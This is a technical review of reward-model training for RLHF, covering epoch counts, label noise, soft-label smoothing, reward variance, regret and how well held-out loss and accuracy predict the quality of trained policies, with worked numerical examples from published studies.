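Most developers train a reward model for one epoch, because a second pass over the same comparisons often raises the held-out loss. Several teams have reported this, though few published measurements. Other experiments found that extra passes did little harm. Wrong labels probably explain part of the disagreement. The choice of measure also matters, because extra passes seem to raise the loss more readily than they worsen the ranking of responses. One pass is a sensible default, but testing more passes costs far less than collecting the labels.

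### The one-epoch rule

Stiennon and colleagues were already making a single pass in 2020, but the usual source for the one-pass rule is the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues. They reported that their 6-billion-parameter reward model quickly overfitted when trained for more than one epoch, and its held-out loss clearly got worse. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. Each batch held 64 prompts, so one pass over the 33,000 prompts took about 516 updates.

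This evidence concerns only the loss. When the same team fine-tuned models on demonstrations, extra passes improved human ratings even after the held-out loss had begun to rise. They reported no similar check for the reward model, so a second pass might have raised its loss without making it worse at ranking answers.

### Repeated answers within one epoch

A reward model can also overfit during its first pass if the comparisons come from ranked lists. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. If a developer shuffles all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass can use the same answer in eight separate updates. When Ouyang and colleagues tried this, the model overfit in one pass.

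By the time the model trains on an answer's eighth comparison, seven earlier updates have raised or lowered that answer's score. The model can then lower its loss by memorizing that the answer usually wins, without learning why people preferred it.

The team solved the problem by keeping all the comparisons from a prompt together. The network scores each of the nine answers once, the loss is the average over the 36 pairs, and the weights change once. This reduced the computation needed for training and greatly improved held-out accuracy and loss. Averaging also gives every prompt the same weight, so a prompt with 36 comparisons doesn't count six times as much as a prompt with 6.

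For other datasets, a developer can work out how often one pass repeats the average answer:

appearances per answer = 2 × comparisons / distinct answers.

In one epoch, each answer appears in 8 comparisons if people fully rank nine answers, 3 if they fully rank four, and 1 if every comparison uses two new answers. Two "one-epoch" runs can therefore involve very different amounts of repetition.

### Later evidence for one pass

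The most detailed training curves come from Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 153,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons, with each pass taking roughly 4,800 updates. During the first pass, performance on the training and held-out pairs improved at almost the same rate. In later passes, training performance kept improving while held-out performance levelled off and then dipped.

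They also observed what they call reward inflation. The model's scores rose noticeably around updates 5,000 and 10,000, close to the ends of the first two passes. The gap between chosen and rejected answers hardly changed, so the model had become no better at telling them apart. A rise in all the scores is harmless in itself because only the differences between them matter.

The model's growing confidence is a more serious problem. By about 10,000 updates, most of the probabilities it gave to human choices were close to 0 or 1. The average gap may not reflect this, because margins on correctly ranked pairs and on mistakes grow in opposite directions.

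*Command A* (2025), which describes a language model from Cohere, gives the strongest warning against a second epoch. It reports that reward models memorise their training data and suffer a "catastrophic collapse" in performance when they train on it again. It gives no measurements, so it is hard to tell how severe the collapse was or whether a lower learning rate would have prevented it.

Cohere's team responded by training in two stages on different data:

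| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | about 4 million, of lower quality | about 350,000, of high quality |
| Source of labels | a group of reward models | mainly strength of human preference, or a group of reward models |
| Peak learning rate | 4 × 10^−5 | 3 × 10^−6 |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 16 |

The first stage lasted one epoch. The team moved a pair from the second stage to the first if the reward models' label contradicted the human one. The extra training therefore used cleaner comparisons, at less than a tenth of the peak learning rate. The finished reward model scored 92.7% on RewardBench, a standard test of how well reward models rank answers, but *Command A* does not compare this method with single-stage training.

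*Nemotron-Cascade* extends the rule to a much larger model, a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on 82,000 pairs. NVIDIA's team tried longer schedules and found that one epoch worked best. They chose between reward models mainly by RewardBench score, so their result probably reflects ranking accuracy as well as loss. They don't report how much worse the longer runs were.

### Evidence that more passes can be harmless

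Gao and colleagues found no difference in the gold score between training for one epoch and training for four, but four times as much data did help. This is consistent with the one-epoch rule in that repetition is a poor substitute for new comparisons, but they found no sign that repetition is harmful.

Singhal and colleagues stopped training when held-out accuracy levelled off, which usually took one or two passes. RewardBench 2 (2025), a harder successor to RewardBench, trained many reward models, and eight of the best eighteen had made two passes. This is evidence against the idea that a second pass normally ruins a reward model. It doesn't prove that two passes are better than one, because the count depends on how many runs of each length the paper tried.

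### Why full convergence can be worse than one step

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) explains overfitting with a simplified reward model, a table with a separate score for each answer. Suppose the first of three answers has a true score of 1 and the other two have true scores of 0. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons between the first and second answers, but only one between the first and third.

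Under Bradley-Terry, the first answer has a 73% chance of winning that single comparison. In the other 27% of cases, the third answer wins, and widening the gap in its favour always lowers the loss. If training continues to convergence, the gap grows without limit and the third answer gets the highest score. A policy trained to maximise that score will then choose an answer whose true score is 0. If the first answer wins, the fitted gap still grows without limit, although the true gap is 1.

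Stopping early avoids this. At the start all the scores are equal, so the model gives every human choice a probability of 1/2. The slope of the loss is then the same for every comparison. In one gradient step, each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount, so an answer's score is proportional to

wins − losses.

For example, suppose answers A and B have each been compared only with answer C. A won 60 of its 100 comparisons, and B won its only one.

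| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Wins minus losses, which sets the score after one step | 20 | 1 |
| Score above C at full convergence | log(60/40) = 0.41 | infinite |

A ranks above B after one step but below it at full convergence. The first ranking seems more sensible, because a single win is weak evidence.

Wins minus losses is still a crude measure. An answer that won all 15 of its comparisons scores only 15 and ranks below A, although it is very probably better. One step keeps answers with few comparisons near the middle of the ranking, rather than penalising them as Zhu and colleagues say. An answer that lost its only comparison scores −1 and ranks above one that lost 60 of 100, which scores −20.

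Real reward models also differ from the table because one epoch contains hundreds or thousands of updates, not one. Most datasets also compare each answer only a few times, so the model has to learn from features that many answers share, such as length or politeness. The argument probably applies best to rare features. If only one comparison in the dataset involves a poem in Latin, a long training run may turn that one person's choice into a confident rule about Latin poems.

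### Replacing the labels with probabilities

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels as well as the model. Each label starts at 1 for the human's choice. After each epoch, the method updates it to

new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × the model's current probability.

They used β = 0.7 for their neural networks. If the model gives the human's choice a probability of 0.6 after the first epoch, the label falls from 1 to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. If the probability is still 0.6 after the next epoch, the label falls to about 0.64.

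A label y between 0 and 1 is called a soft label, and the loss on the comparison becomes

−y log σ(margin) − (1 − y) log[1 − σ(margin)].

This loss is lowest when σ(margin) = y, which means a margin of log[y/(1 − y)]. The best margin is 0.94 for a label of 0.72 and infinite for a label of 1. Cohere's team used fixed soft labels in its second stage for a similar purpose. Its most trusted comparisons had a label of 0.999, for which the best margin is 6.9, and trusted ties had a label of 0.5, for which it is 0.

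In the theory, the method works because the model learns common comparisons faster than rare ones. It reaches roughly the right margin on common comparisons before their labels have changed much. On rare ones, its predicted probability stays near 1/2 at first and the label falls to match it, so the single win has little effect on the final score.

Zhu and colleagues tested iterative smoothing on reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They relabelled pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset by sampling new labels from a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model under the Bradley-Terry model. The held-out loss began to rise after one or two epochs of ordinary training, but with iterative smoothing it kept falling until training converged.

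They then ran PPO on a 125-million-parameter policy, using the lowest-loss checkpoint from each method. The gold score fell after a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the smoothed one. This is encouraging, although the models were small and no humans judged the answers.

Developers who use this method still need to watch held-out loss. Zhu and colleagues found it helpful to return to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, in case bad soft labels had damaged the model. That step also limits how far the loss can rise, so the soft labels may not be the only reason the curve is smooth. Their equations also have only one resting point, where the two answers in a pair score the same, so in theory a model trained for long enough would lose what it had learned from the common comparisons too.

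### What may explain the disagreement

The experiments differ in their labels and in what they measured, as well as in model size.

| Experiment | Reward model | Labels | Measure | Effect of further passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 6B | human | held-out loss | quickly worse |
| Wang, Zheng and colleagues | 7B | human | held-out performance | no gain, then a dip |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 72B | mostly human, some synthetic | mainly RewardBench | worse than one pass |
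| Zhu and colleagues | 125M to 3B | gold model, random errors | held-out loss | worse after one or two passes |
| Gao and colleagues | up to 3B | gold model, no errors | gold score | no difference |

None of them tested the possible explanations against one another, so the rest of this comparison is inference.

Label noise is the best-supported explanation for why extra passes sometimes do harm. Four passes did no harm when Gao and colleagues trained on labels without errors, but the loss rose after one or two when Zhu and colleagues trained on labels with random errors. A model has little chance to memorise a wrong label in one pass, but the chance grows with each further pass.

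Wang, Zheng and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained ten reward models on the same human comparisons in different orders and averaged the margins. For about a quarter of the training pairs the average was negative, which means the models tended to score the response people had rejected higher, even after training on that pair. GPT-4's choices give some support to these scores. Among held-out pairs ranked in a similar way, its choices matched the human labels on only 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest averages, compared with 96% of the 500 with the highest.

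The ordinary reward model's accuracy on the original held-out labels peaked at around 4,500 updates and then declined. When the team left out the suspect labels by training only on pairs with high average margins, held-out accuracy did not fall as training continued. Reversing or softening the suspect labels also made performance more stable.

Some of these labels may not be wrong, though. The ordinary model scored higher on the original held-out labels than the models trained on corrected data. The team attributes this to the ordinary model fitting the noise, but purely random errors can't help a model predict new labels. Some of the suspect choices must therefore have followed a pattern, perhaps a habit of the labellers or a real preference that GPT-4 didn't share.

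Noise also can't be the whole explanation. When the team trained only on the tenth of the data with the highest average margins, where the labels were probably among the most reliable, the training loss soon fell to nearly zero and the held-out loss rose. The model seems to have learned superficial patterns and become too confident in them, and soft labels helped.

These two results are consistent if clean labels prevent extra passes from harming a model's rankings but still let its loss rise. As a model becomes more confident, its loss can rise while it ranks just as many pairs correctly. Gao and colleagues used best-of-n and PPO to measure the gold score, and best-of-n depends only on the ranking. Their four-epoch models could have been overconfident without scoring any worse under best-of-n.

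The learning rate looks less important. Optimizers such as Adam change each weight by at most roughly the learning rate at every update, so the peak rate times the number of updates gives a crude limit on how far a weight can move in one pass. The limit is 0.0006 for *Nemotron-Cascade*, 0.005 for Ouyang and colleagues and 0.024 for Wang, Zheng and colleagues. Two passes at NVIDIA's settings would allow much less movement than one pass at the settings of Wang, Zheng and colleagues, yet NVIDIA's team preferred one pass. Training on the same labels again may therefore matter more than how far the weights move in total.

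Larger models can memorise more from each pass, which might explain why one pass was enough for the 72-billion-parameter model. But Zhu and colleagues saw the loss rise after one or two passes even in models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, so using a small model doesn't reliably prevent overfitting.

When the same answer appears in several comparisons, one epoch can have the effect of several, which could explain why a particular team's reward model overfits early. This repetition probably doesn't explain the problems Ouyang and colleagues had with further epochs, because the training set-up they describe already kept each prompt's comparisons together.

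The model's starting point also affects how much training it needs. NVIDIA's team tried starting from WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter model already trained on about 15 million preference pairs. The reward model that started from WorldPM did better early in training, so a developer who stopped then would have chosen it. But one that started from an ordinary chat model eventually caught up and finished slightly ahead on RewardBench, at 95.2% against 94.1%.

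### Why a midway checkpoint is not a one-epoch run

The learning rate usually falls during a training run. When it does, comparing a checkpoint saved after the first epoch of a two-epoch run with the final model is not a fair test of one epoch against two.

Ouyang and colleagues used a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate along a smooth curve to 10% of its starting value. With a starting rate of L and a planned length of T updates, the rate after t updates is

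L × {0.1 + 0.45 × [1 + cos(πt/T)]}.

Their starting learning rate was 9 × 10^−6. After one epoch, the rate is 0.9 × 10^−6 in a run planned for one epoch and 4.95 × 10^−6, or 5.5 times as high, in a run planned for two.

The difference matters because each batch pulls the weights in a partly random direction. Large updates keep the weights moving around a good solution, while the small updates at the end of a run let them settle. The midway checkpoint hasn't had those small updates. It has also trained at a higher average learning rate, about 1.5 times that of the complete one-epoch run, so it may have memorised more of the data.

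Suppose the held-out loss in a two-epoch run is 0.58 at the midpoint and 0.57 at the end. The whole improvement might come from the falling learning rate, so it doesn't show that a second epoch helps. A run planned for one epoch could have reached 0.56.

The bias normally makes one epoch look worse than it is, so a midway checkpoint that still beats the final model is fairly convincing evidence for stopping there. If Wang, Zheng and colleagues' curves came from a single long run with a falling learning rate, a run planned for one epoch would probably have done better than their curves suggest.

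Comparing one, two and three epochs fairly requires a separate run for each, with its own learning-rate schedule. The three runs make six passes in total, which cost about $350 at the earlier estimate of $58 a pass for a 7-billion-parameter model and 100,000 comparisons. The labels cost at least $10,000. A cheaper option is to train once at a constant learning rate, save a copy after each epoch, and train each copy briefly at a falling rate before comparing them. The extra training should use comparisons the copy has already seen, or the copies will also differ in how much data they had.

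## Does the reward model with the lowest held-out loss train the best policy?

The reward model with the lowest held-out loss often doesn't train the best policy. Large differences in held-out loss or accuracy usually predict which policy will be better, particularly with best-of-n, but small differences, such as those between neighbouring checkpoints, predict it poorly. In one test, a judge with 79.2% held-out accuracy trained a better policy than a later checkpoint of the same judge with 82.3%. Most of the evidence concerns accuracy rather than loss, and nearly all of it relies on a gold reward model instead of people.

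### What the stopping rule assumes

The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss may not be the best at scoring the answers a policy writes during training. The held-out pairs are a fixed sample, and the policy's answers become less like that sample as it learns. The average loss also gives every pair equal weight, while optimisation pushes the policy towards whichever answers the reward model overrates most. Even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can fail if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy usually writes, because the policy then has little to learn from.

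### Low error without low regret

Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best one it could have become. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, adapted a definition from earlier work, including a 2024 paper by Fluri and colleagues. Among policies within a given KL divergence of the starting policy,

regret = (best − achieved) / (best − worst),

where each term is an average true reward. A regret of 0 is ideal and 1 is the worst possible.

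Low average error doesn't guarantee low regret. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting policy's answers is excellent, with a true reward of 1, and one in 1,000 is terrible, with a true reward of 0. The rest lie in between. The reward model scores terrible answers above all others, but correctly ranks every pair that doesn't contain one. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain exactly one terrible answer, so the reward model is 99.8% accurate.

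A policy trained hard against this model ends up writing only terrible answers. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is log 1,000, or about 6.9. A policy that writes only excellent answers has the same divergence, so the regret is 1. Best-of-n has the same problem, but it worsens gradually as n grows. The chance that the candidates include a terrible answer, which then wins, is 1.6% for n = 16 and 63% for n = 1,000.

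The flaw would barely change the held-out loss. A set of 1,000 pairs would contain about two of these mistakes, and with margins of −3 they would add only 0.006 to the average loss. Making the terrible answers a thousand times rarer only doubles the KL divergence needed to reach them, to 13.8, so it helps less than it might seem to.

Training doesn't always find such answers, though. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied policy gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO. They prove for a simplified policy that wrong scores on answers it rarely writes have almost no effect over a limited training time. Rare errors are more dangerous in long runs, because the probability an answer must stay below for this guarantee to hold falls exponentially with training time.

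### Reward variance

A reward model can also rank every pair correctly and still train a policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains this through reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to one policy's answers to one prompt. Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn from that policy, whereas accuracy does not depend on the size of these differences.

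In this invented example, A is the best answer and D the worst. Both reward models' scores span the full range from −1 to 1, so they differ in more than scale.

| Answer | Policy's probability | Flat model's score | Less accurate model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| B | 40% | 0.99 | 0.0 |
| C | 40% | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| D | almost 0 | −1.00 | −1.0 |

The flat model ranks all six pairs correctly, while the other gets B and C the wrong way round. If the policy has a separate adjustable number, or logit, for each answer, policy gradient training changes that number at the rate

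probability × (score − average score).

For answer A, this is 0.2 × (1 − 0.988) = 0.0024 with the flat model and 0.2 × (1 − 0.24) = 0.152 with the less accurate one. The policy therefore initially learns to write A about 63 times as fast with the less accurate model.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least inversely proportional to the cube root of the average reward variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The gradient starts small when the variance is low, but they also had to prove that it can't grow quickly once training begins.

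They also construct an extreme case in which a policy improves arbitrarily more slowly when trained with a perfectly accurate reward model than with one whose accuracy is at most 2/N, where N is the number of possible answers. Any given answer appears in 2/N of the pairs, so the less accurate reward model could rank one good answer correctly against all the others and be wrong about every other pair.

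The extreme case uses a policy with a separate logit for each answer, and all the proofs assume exact gradients, which real training only estimates. But Razin and colleagues report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. In some of these experiments, training on a proxy reward model with higher variance led to better results than training on the true reward.

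GRPO should reduce the problem because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. In the example, that would give A similar advantages under both models, 1.60 and 1.99. But the division also magnifies any random errors in the flat model's scores.

Held-out loss is a better test for flatness than accuracy is, provided the held-out pairs resemble the policy's answers. On pairs drawn from A, B and C, the flat model's loss would be about 0.69, hardly better than if it gave every answer the same score. On pairs that compare D with a better answer, its loss would be about 0.13. A developer who tests only on the second kind of pair would see a low loss, even though the reward model would train this policy poorly. The same reward model could work well for a weaker policy that often writes D.

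### Evidence that held-out results carry over

Gao and colleagues provide the evidence most favourable to the stopping rule. They compared held-out loss with the gold score of the best of 1,000 answers, and found weak support for the idea that reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimisation.

The test conditions were favourable. The held-out pairs came from the same policy that generated the best-of-n candidates, and the gold labels contained no random errors. Most of the points were averages over several random seeds, which smooths out differences between runs. A developer choosing a checkpoint usually has only one run and much smaller differences in loss to go on.

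*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found a strong link for accuracy. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

The team tested 113 reward models on this benchmark, then used each one to pick one of 16 answers to each prompt from seven other tests. A model's average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average result of the answers it picked. Of the benchmark's categories, the factual questions predicted that result best.

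This correlation depends partly on how much the reward models differed. If the relation is linear with constant scatter, the correlation would be about 0.40 among reward models whose scores vary only a quarter as much. Checkpoints from late in the same run may vary even less. The result therefore supports using accuracy to separate weak reward models from strong ones, but not to choose between two similar ones.

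Wen and colleagues found somewhat weaker correlations. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each reward model as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they divided the gain in gold score from optimising the other model by the gain from optimising the gold model directly.

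Accuracy correlated with this ratio at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. Policies trained on reward models with similar accuracy could still perform quite differently. Wen and colleagues also ranked the most accurate reward model's policy against the alternatives. The average of 1/rank was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. A policy that always came first would score 1, and one that always came second would score 0.5.

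### Which held-out pairs predict best

The choice of held-out pairs affected these correlations. Accuracy predicted the outcome of best-of-n best when the pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one, while pairs comparing a top answer with a middling one were better for predicting the outcome of PPO. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO pushing the policy further, so that the reward model has to distinguish between answers that are already good. Ordinary held-out pairs may contain few such answers.

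Replacing the benchmark's original answers with answers from the starting policy did not consistently help. The rank correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n but rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. The policy wrote those answers before optimisation, so they couldn't be used to test how well a reward model would judge the policy's later answers.

When GPT-4o rewrote more of the test prompts, accuracy predicted the PPO results less well. The effect on predictions of best-of-n results was smaller. For the same labelling budget, collecting more answers to each prompt strengthened the correlation between accuracy and policy performance. The extra answers test whether a reward model can pick the best of several candidates, as best-of-n requires.

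### When similar reward models train different policies

Even reward models trained on the same data can behave differently under optimisation. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five 44-million-parameter reward models with the same data and settings but different random seeds, and later combined them into an ensemble.

The team tested each reward model with best-of-n, using up to 12,500 answers per prompt and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The reward model with the highest held-out loss did not overoptimise, but others with lower losses did.

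This result shows that the random seed can affect robustness in a way that held-out loss doesn't predict. It doesn't show that a higher loss is an advantage, because there were only five models and Coste and colleagues describe the differences in loss as minor. A reward model can also prevent a decline in the gold score without producing the highest gold score.

The link between accuracy and policy quality also weakened when Malik and colleagues used PPO instead of best-of-n. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine tests, which was 54.1 before training. The weakest reward models led to worse policies, but where the reward model and policy were well matched, every reward model with a benchmark score from 49.8 to 68.5 produced a policy that scored around 60.

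On such a plateau, the choice between two good reward model checkpoints may hardly matter. But Malik and colleagues reported each policy's best intermediate checkpoint, so a reward model that harmed the policy only late in policy training could still look as good as the others. Developers who can't test the policy often enough to find its best checkpoint may see larger differences between reward models.

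### Lineage mismatch

Some of the highest-scoring reward models in these PPO runs barely improved the policy. The policy's performance dropped most when it and the reward model started from different fine-tuned models. The policy was a Tulu model, while the reward models that failed were based on Llama 3.1 Instruct. Both were fine-tuned from the same Llama 3.1 base model, but that didn't prevent the drop.

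Results were also worse when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues tried a weaker KL penalty in the runs with mismatched starting models, and the gap remained.

Benchmark scores still predicted best-of-16 results well, although the candidate answers came from the same Tulu policy. Best-of-16 stays close to that policy, with a KL divergence of about 1.8. This suggests that the mismatch is harmful mainly after training has moved the policy further, although the experiment doesn't establish the cause. Low reward variance could also contribute, since a reward model that separates one policy's answers well may give nearly equal scores to another's.

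Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the reward model itself. Checkpoints from one training run all start from the same model, so lineage can't explain differences between them. It matters more when a developer compares reward models from different sources.

### Errors that can help

Accuracy may also predict policy quality poorly because it weights all mistakes equally. Shang and colleagues show that some mistakes do no harm in policy gradient training and that others can speed it up.

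Their main example involves a mediocre answer that the policy already writes often. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the rest. The starting policy writes the best answer 1% of the time, the mediocre one 30% and bad ones 69%, so its average reward is −0.44. By the same formula as before, these are the rates at which training changes the logits:

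| Reward used in training | Best answer | Mediocre answer |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.0144 | 0.372 |
| Mediocre answer wrongly scored −1 | 0.0198 | −0.006 |

With the true reward, the mediocre answer's logit rises about 26 times as fast as the best answer's. Once the policy writes the mediocre answer almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8. The best answer's reward is then only 0.2 above average, and the answer has become even rarer, so the policy nearly stops improving. Training on the wrong score avoids this delay because it makes the mediocre answer less likely. The delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

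The proof covers a simplified policy in which training on one answer doesn't directly affect the others. Learning to write a mediocre answer may also help a real language model write a better one, and the team's further analysis shows that similarity between the two answers can remove the problem.

A related experiment did find the same kind of delay in a real 1.7-billion-parameter model, which had to meet two constraints in each answer. When the model started out much better at one of the two, giving half credit for meeting only one could lead it to learn just the easier one. Rewarding only answers that met both could get it to learn both.

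Shang and colleagues used the theory to design a harm-aware version of accuracy. It doesn't count a wrong ranking as a mistake if every rejected answer scores below the average score of the policy's own answers, because training is unlikely to make those rejected answers more common. For example, suppose the policy's answers average 0.5, the preferred answer scores 0.1 and the rejected one scores 0.3. This ranking is a mistake under ordinary accuracy but not under the harm-aware version. Another variant gives more weight to answers the policy is likely to write.

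The measure requires sampling from the policy, but this takes little compute compared with a training run. One weakness is that it also does not penalize a reward model for scoring a very good answer below average. In the example, training would push the policy away from both the preferred answer and the rejected one.

The team tested these measures on four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained each model three times with each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement with a separate gold reward model. They used RLOO, an algorithm that has no critic and compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt.

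Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Weighting by probability didn't help consistently. With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.29, which makes it hard to tell how much better harm-aware accuracy is. Similar results with other prompts and another gold model make the general pattern more convincing.

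### Testing checkpoints of the same judge

Raychev and colleagues came closest to testing the choice that developers face when they stop training. They saved checkpoints of a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving its verdict on two stories, then used these checkpoints to train policies with online DPO. The judge's accuracy on held-out story pairs, measured against the 32-billion-parameter gold judge's choices, rose throughout its training:

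| Judge's training steps | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59.7% |
| 50 | 61.5% |
| 100 | 64.5% |
| 150 | 68.7% |
| 200 | 71.5% |
| 250 | 79.2% |
| 300 | 82.3% |

The gold judge rated the policy trained with the 250-step checkpoint above the one trained with the 300-step checkpoint. Held-out accuracy was still improving between those steps, so a developer who used it to choose a checkpoint would have chosen the worse one. The improvement also means that ordinary overfitting can't explain the result.

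The result needs repeating before developers rely on it. The team trained the policies on 40,000 prompts, compared with 90,000 in its main experiments, and didn't report the size of the gap between the two policies. It also didn't repeat the policy training with different random seeds, so chance could account for the reversal. The team didn't measure comparison loss, which might have been lower for either checkpoint.

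The same study found a more extensive mismatch when it compared judges that reasoned first with judges that gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size, but the verdict-only judge trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. The table shows the verdict-only judge's lead in Elo points, based on each run's five best policy checkpoints.

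| Policy | Judge | Verdict-only lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −19 | −59 to 25 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 94 | 48 to 134 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 24 | −2 to 65 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 159 | 133 to 214 |
| 4B | 4B | 141 | 93 to 189 |
| 4B | 8B | 25 | −18 to 88 |
| 4B | 14B | 193 | 134 to 257 |
| 8B | 4B | 243 | 189 to 343 |

The average lead was 107 points, which corresponds to winning about 65% of comparisons. Policies trained by verdict-only judges also lost less between their peak and the end of training, an average of 60 points compared with 130 for policies trained by reasoning judges. The intervals reflect only the uncertainty in rating these particular answers, not how much the results would vary if the models were trained again.

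The two kinds of judge also learned differently, so this result doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge worse at training policies. The verdict-only judges learned from the correct verdicts by ordinary fine-tuning, while the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning. Raychev and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that the reasoning judges may have learned arguments that gave the right verdict on the training stories but became unreliable on the policy's stories.

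They also point out that two judges with the same error rate can affect the policy differently. In online DPO, a wrong verdict pushes the policy in the opposite direction from a correct one, and the size of the push depends on the pair. They showed each pair to the judge in both orders and discarded it if the verdicts cancelled out, so judges with the same error rate could still train the policy on different pairs.

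The gold judge is again the main reason for caution. Its agreement with Reddit votes on human-written stories doesn't show that it can judge stories from a heavily optimised policy. It may also share preferences with the smaller verdict-only judges, since it is a verdict-only judge from the same model family.

The team checked part of the result with a different judge, a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family. It compared 80 pairs of stories from policies at their peak and chose the verdict-only side in 42 (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%).

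| Size of the judges that trained the policies | Verdict-only win rate implied by gold ratings | Win rate with the new judge |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | about 68% | 43% |
| 14B | about 82% | 63% |

The advantage was much smaller with the new judge, which slightly preferred the reasoning side with the 4-billion-parameter judges. This comparison weakens the case for verdict-only judges, although the sample is small, the new judge used different criteria, and the comparison didn't include the 250- and 300-step checkpoints.

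All the trained judges in this study compared creative writing and output their verdicts as text. A conventional reward model trains on score margins instead, so its best checkpoint might come earlier or later in training. The study also used neither PPO nor best-of-n. It is good evidence that higher accuracy doesn't always mean a better policy, but it doesn't justify stopping every reward model just before its accuracy peaks.

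### What held-out loss can rule out

Held-out results are still useful for rejecting poor reward models. The reward models that Gao and colleagues trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed near chance on held-out data and were of little use for improving the gold score. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, reward models with the lowest benchmark scores generally trained weaker policies.

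Raychev and colleagues found a similar advantage when they compared trained judges with untrained ones. Training the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge raised its accuracy from 60% to 83%, and the peak rating of the policy trained with it rose from 542 to 803. With verdict-only judges, the peak rose from 476 to 961. But by step 460, the trained reasoning judge's policy was rated 501, compared with 542 for the untrained judge's. So the benefit of using a much more accurate judge may not last if policy training continues too long.

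Before rejecting a checkpoint for its high loss, the developer should rescale the margins to correct for overconfidence, then compare losses on the same held-out pairs. Suppose the lowest rescaled loss is 0.560 and the standard error of each difference from it is 0.007. A checkpoint at 0.600 is clearly worse, and the developer can reasonably discard it. A checkpoint at 0.570 is too close to reject on this evidence, so it makes sense to keep both it and the checkpoint with the lowest loss, then choose between them by testing the policies they train.

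## What else can decide when to stop?

Developers can test reward model checkpoints on answers closer to those the policy will write. Such tests cost about $100 to $10,000 for five checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The best-of-n test with a stronger judge is probably the best value, but some failures appear only in a trial run of policy training. Averaging several reward models makes the choice of checkpoint less important but doesn't correct errors they all share. Developers can also accept an imperfect reward model and stop training the policy early.

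### Fresh comparisons

The simplest test still uses held-out comparisons, but with new answers. The developer samples two answers per prompt from a policy partway through its training, asks people which is better, and computes each reward model checkpoint's rescaled loss and accuracy on these comparisons. The same labels can be used for every checkpoint.

This can find errors on answers that the original held-out pairs don't cover. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. At 770 million parameters, the models' held-out accuracies on summaries averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 percentage points. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining seeds were used to select the best of the same 16 answers, their selections differed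 more than half the time. Their rankings of the policy's answers also became less similar during PPO, particularly with a weak KL penalty.

Some of those reward models must have been wrong about the new answers, and fresh labels could have shown which. The team didn't collect any, so the result shows that testing on held-out pairs misses something, but not that testing on fresh comparisons would identify the checkpoint that trains the best policy.

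A policy trained against one checkpoint tends to write answers that the checkpoint overrates, so using its answers biases the test against that checkpoint. It would be fairer to use answers from a policy trained in an earlier round, or an equal mix of answers from policies trained against each checkpoint.

### Best-of-n with each checkpoint

In a best-of-n test, each checkpoint scores n answers to each of several hundred prompts, and a stronger judge or a group of people rates the top-scoring answer to each prompt. The test detects a reward model that ranks most pairs correctly but gives its highest scores to bad answers.

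The checkpoints can share one pool of N answers, which also provides results for smaller values of n. Coste and colleagues sorted the pool by reward model score. The answer in position i from the bottom has the highest score in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible sets of n answers, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four answers and n = 2, the top answer has the highest score in three of the six sets, the next in two and the third in one. Weighting the judge's score for each answer by its share of the sets gives the average result for n = 2 without generating more answers.

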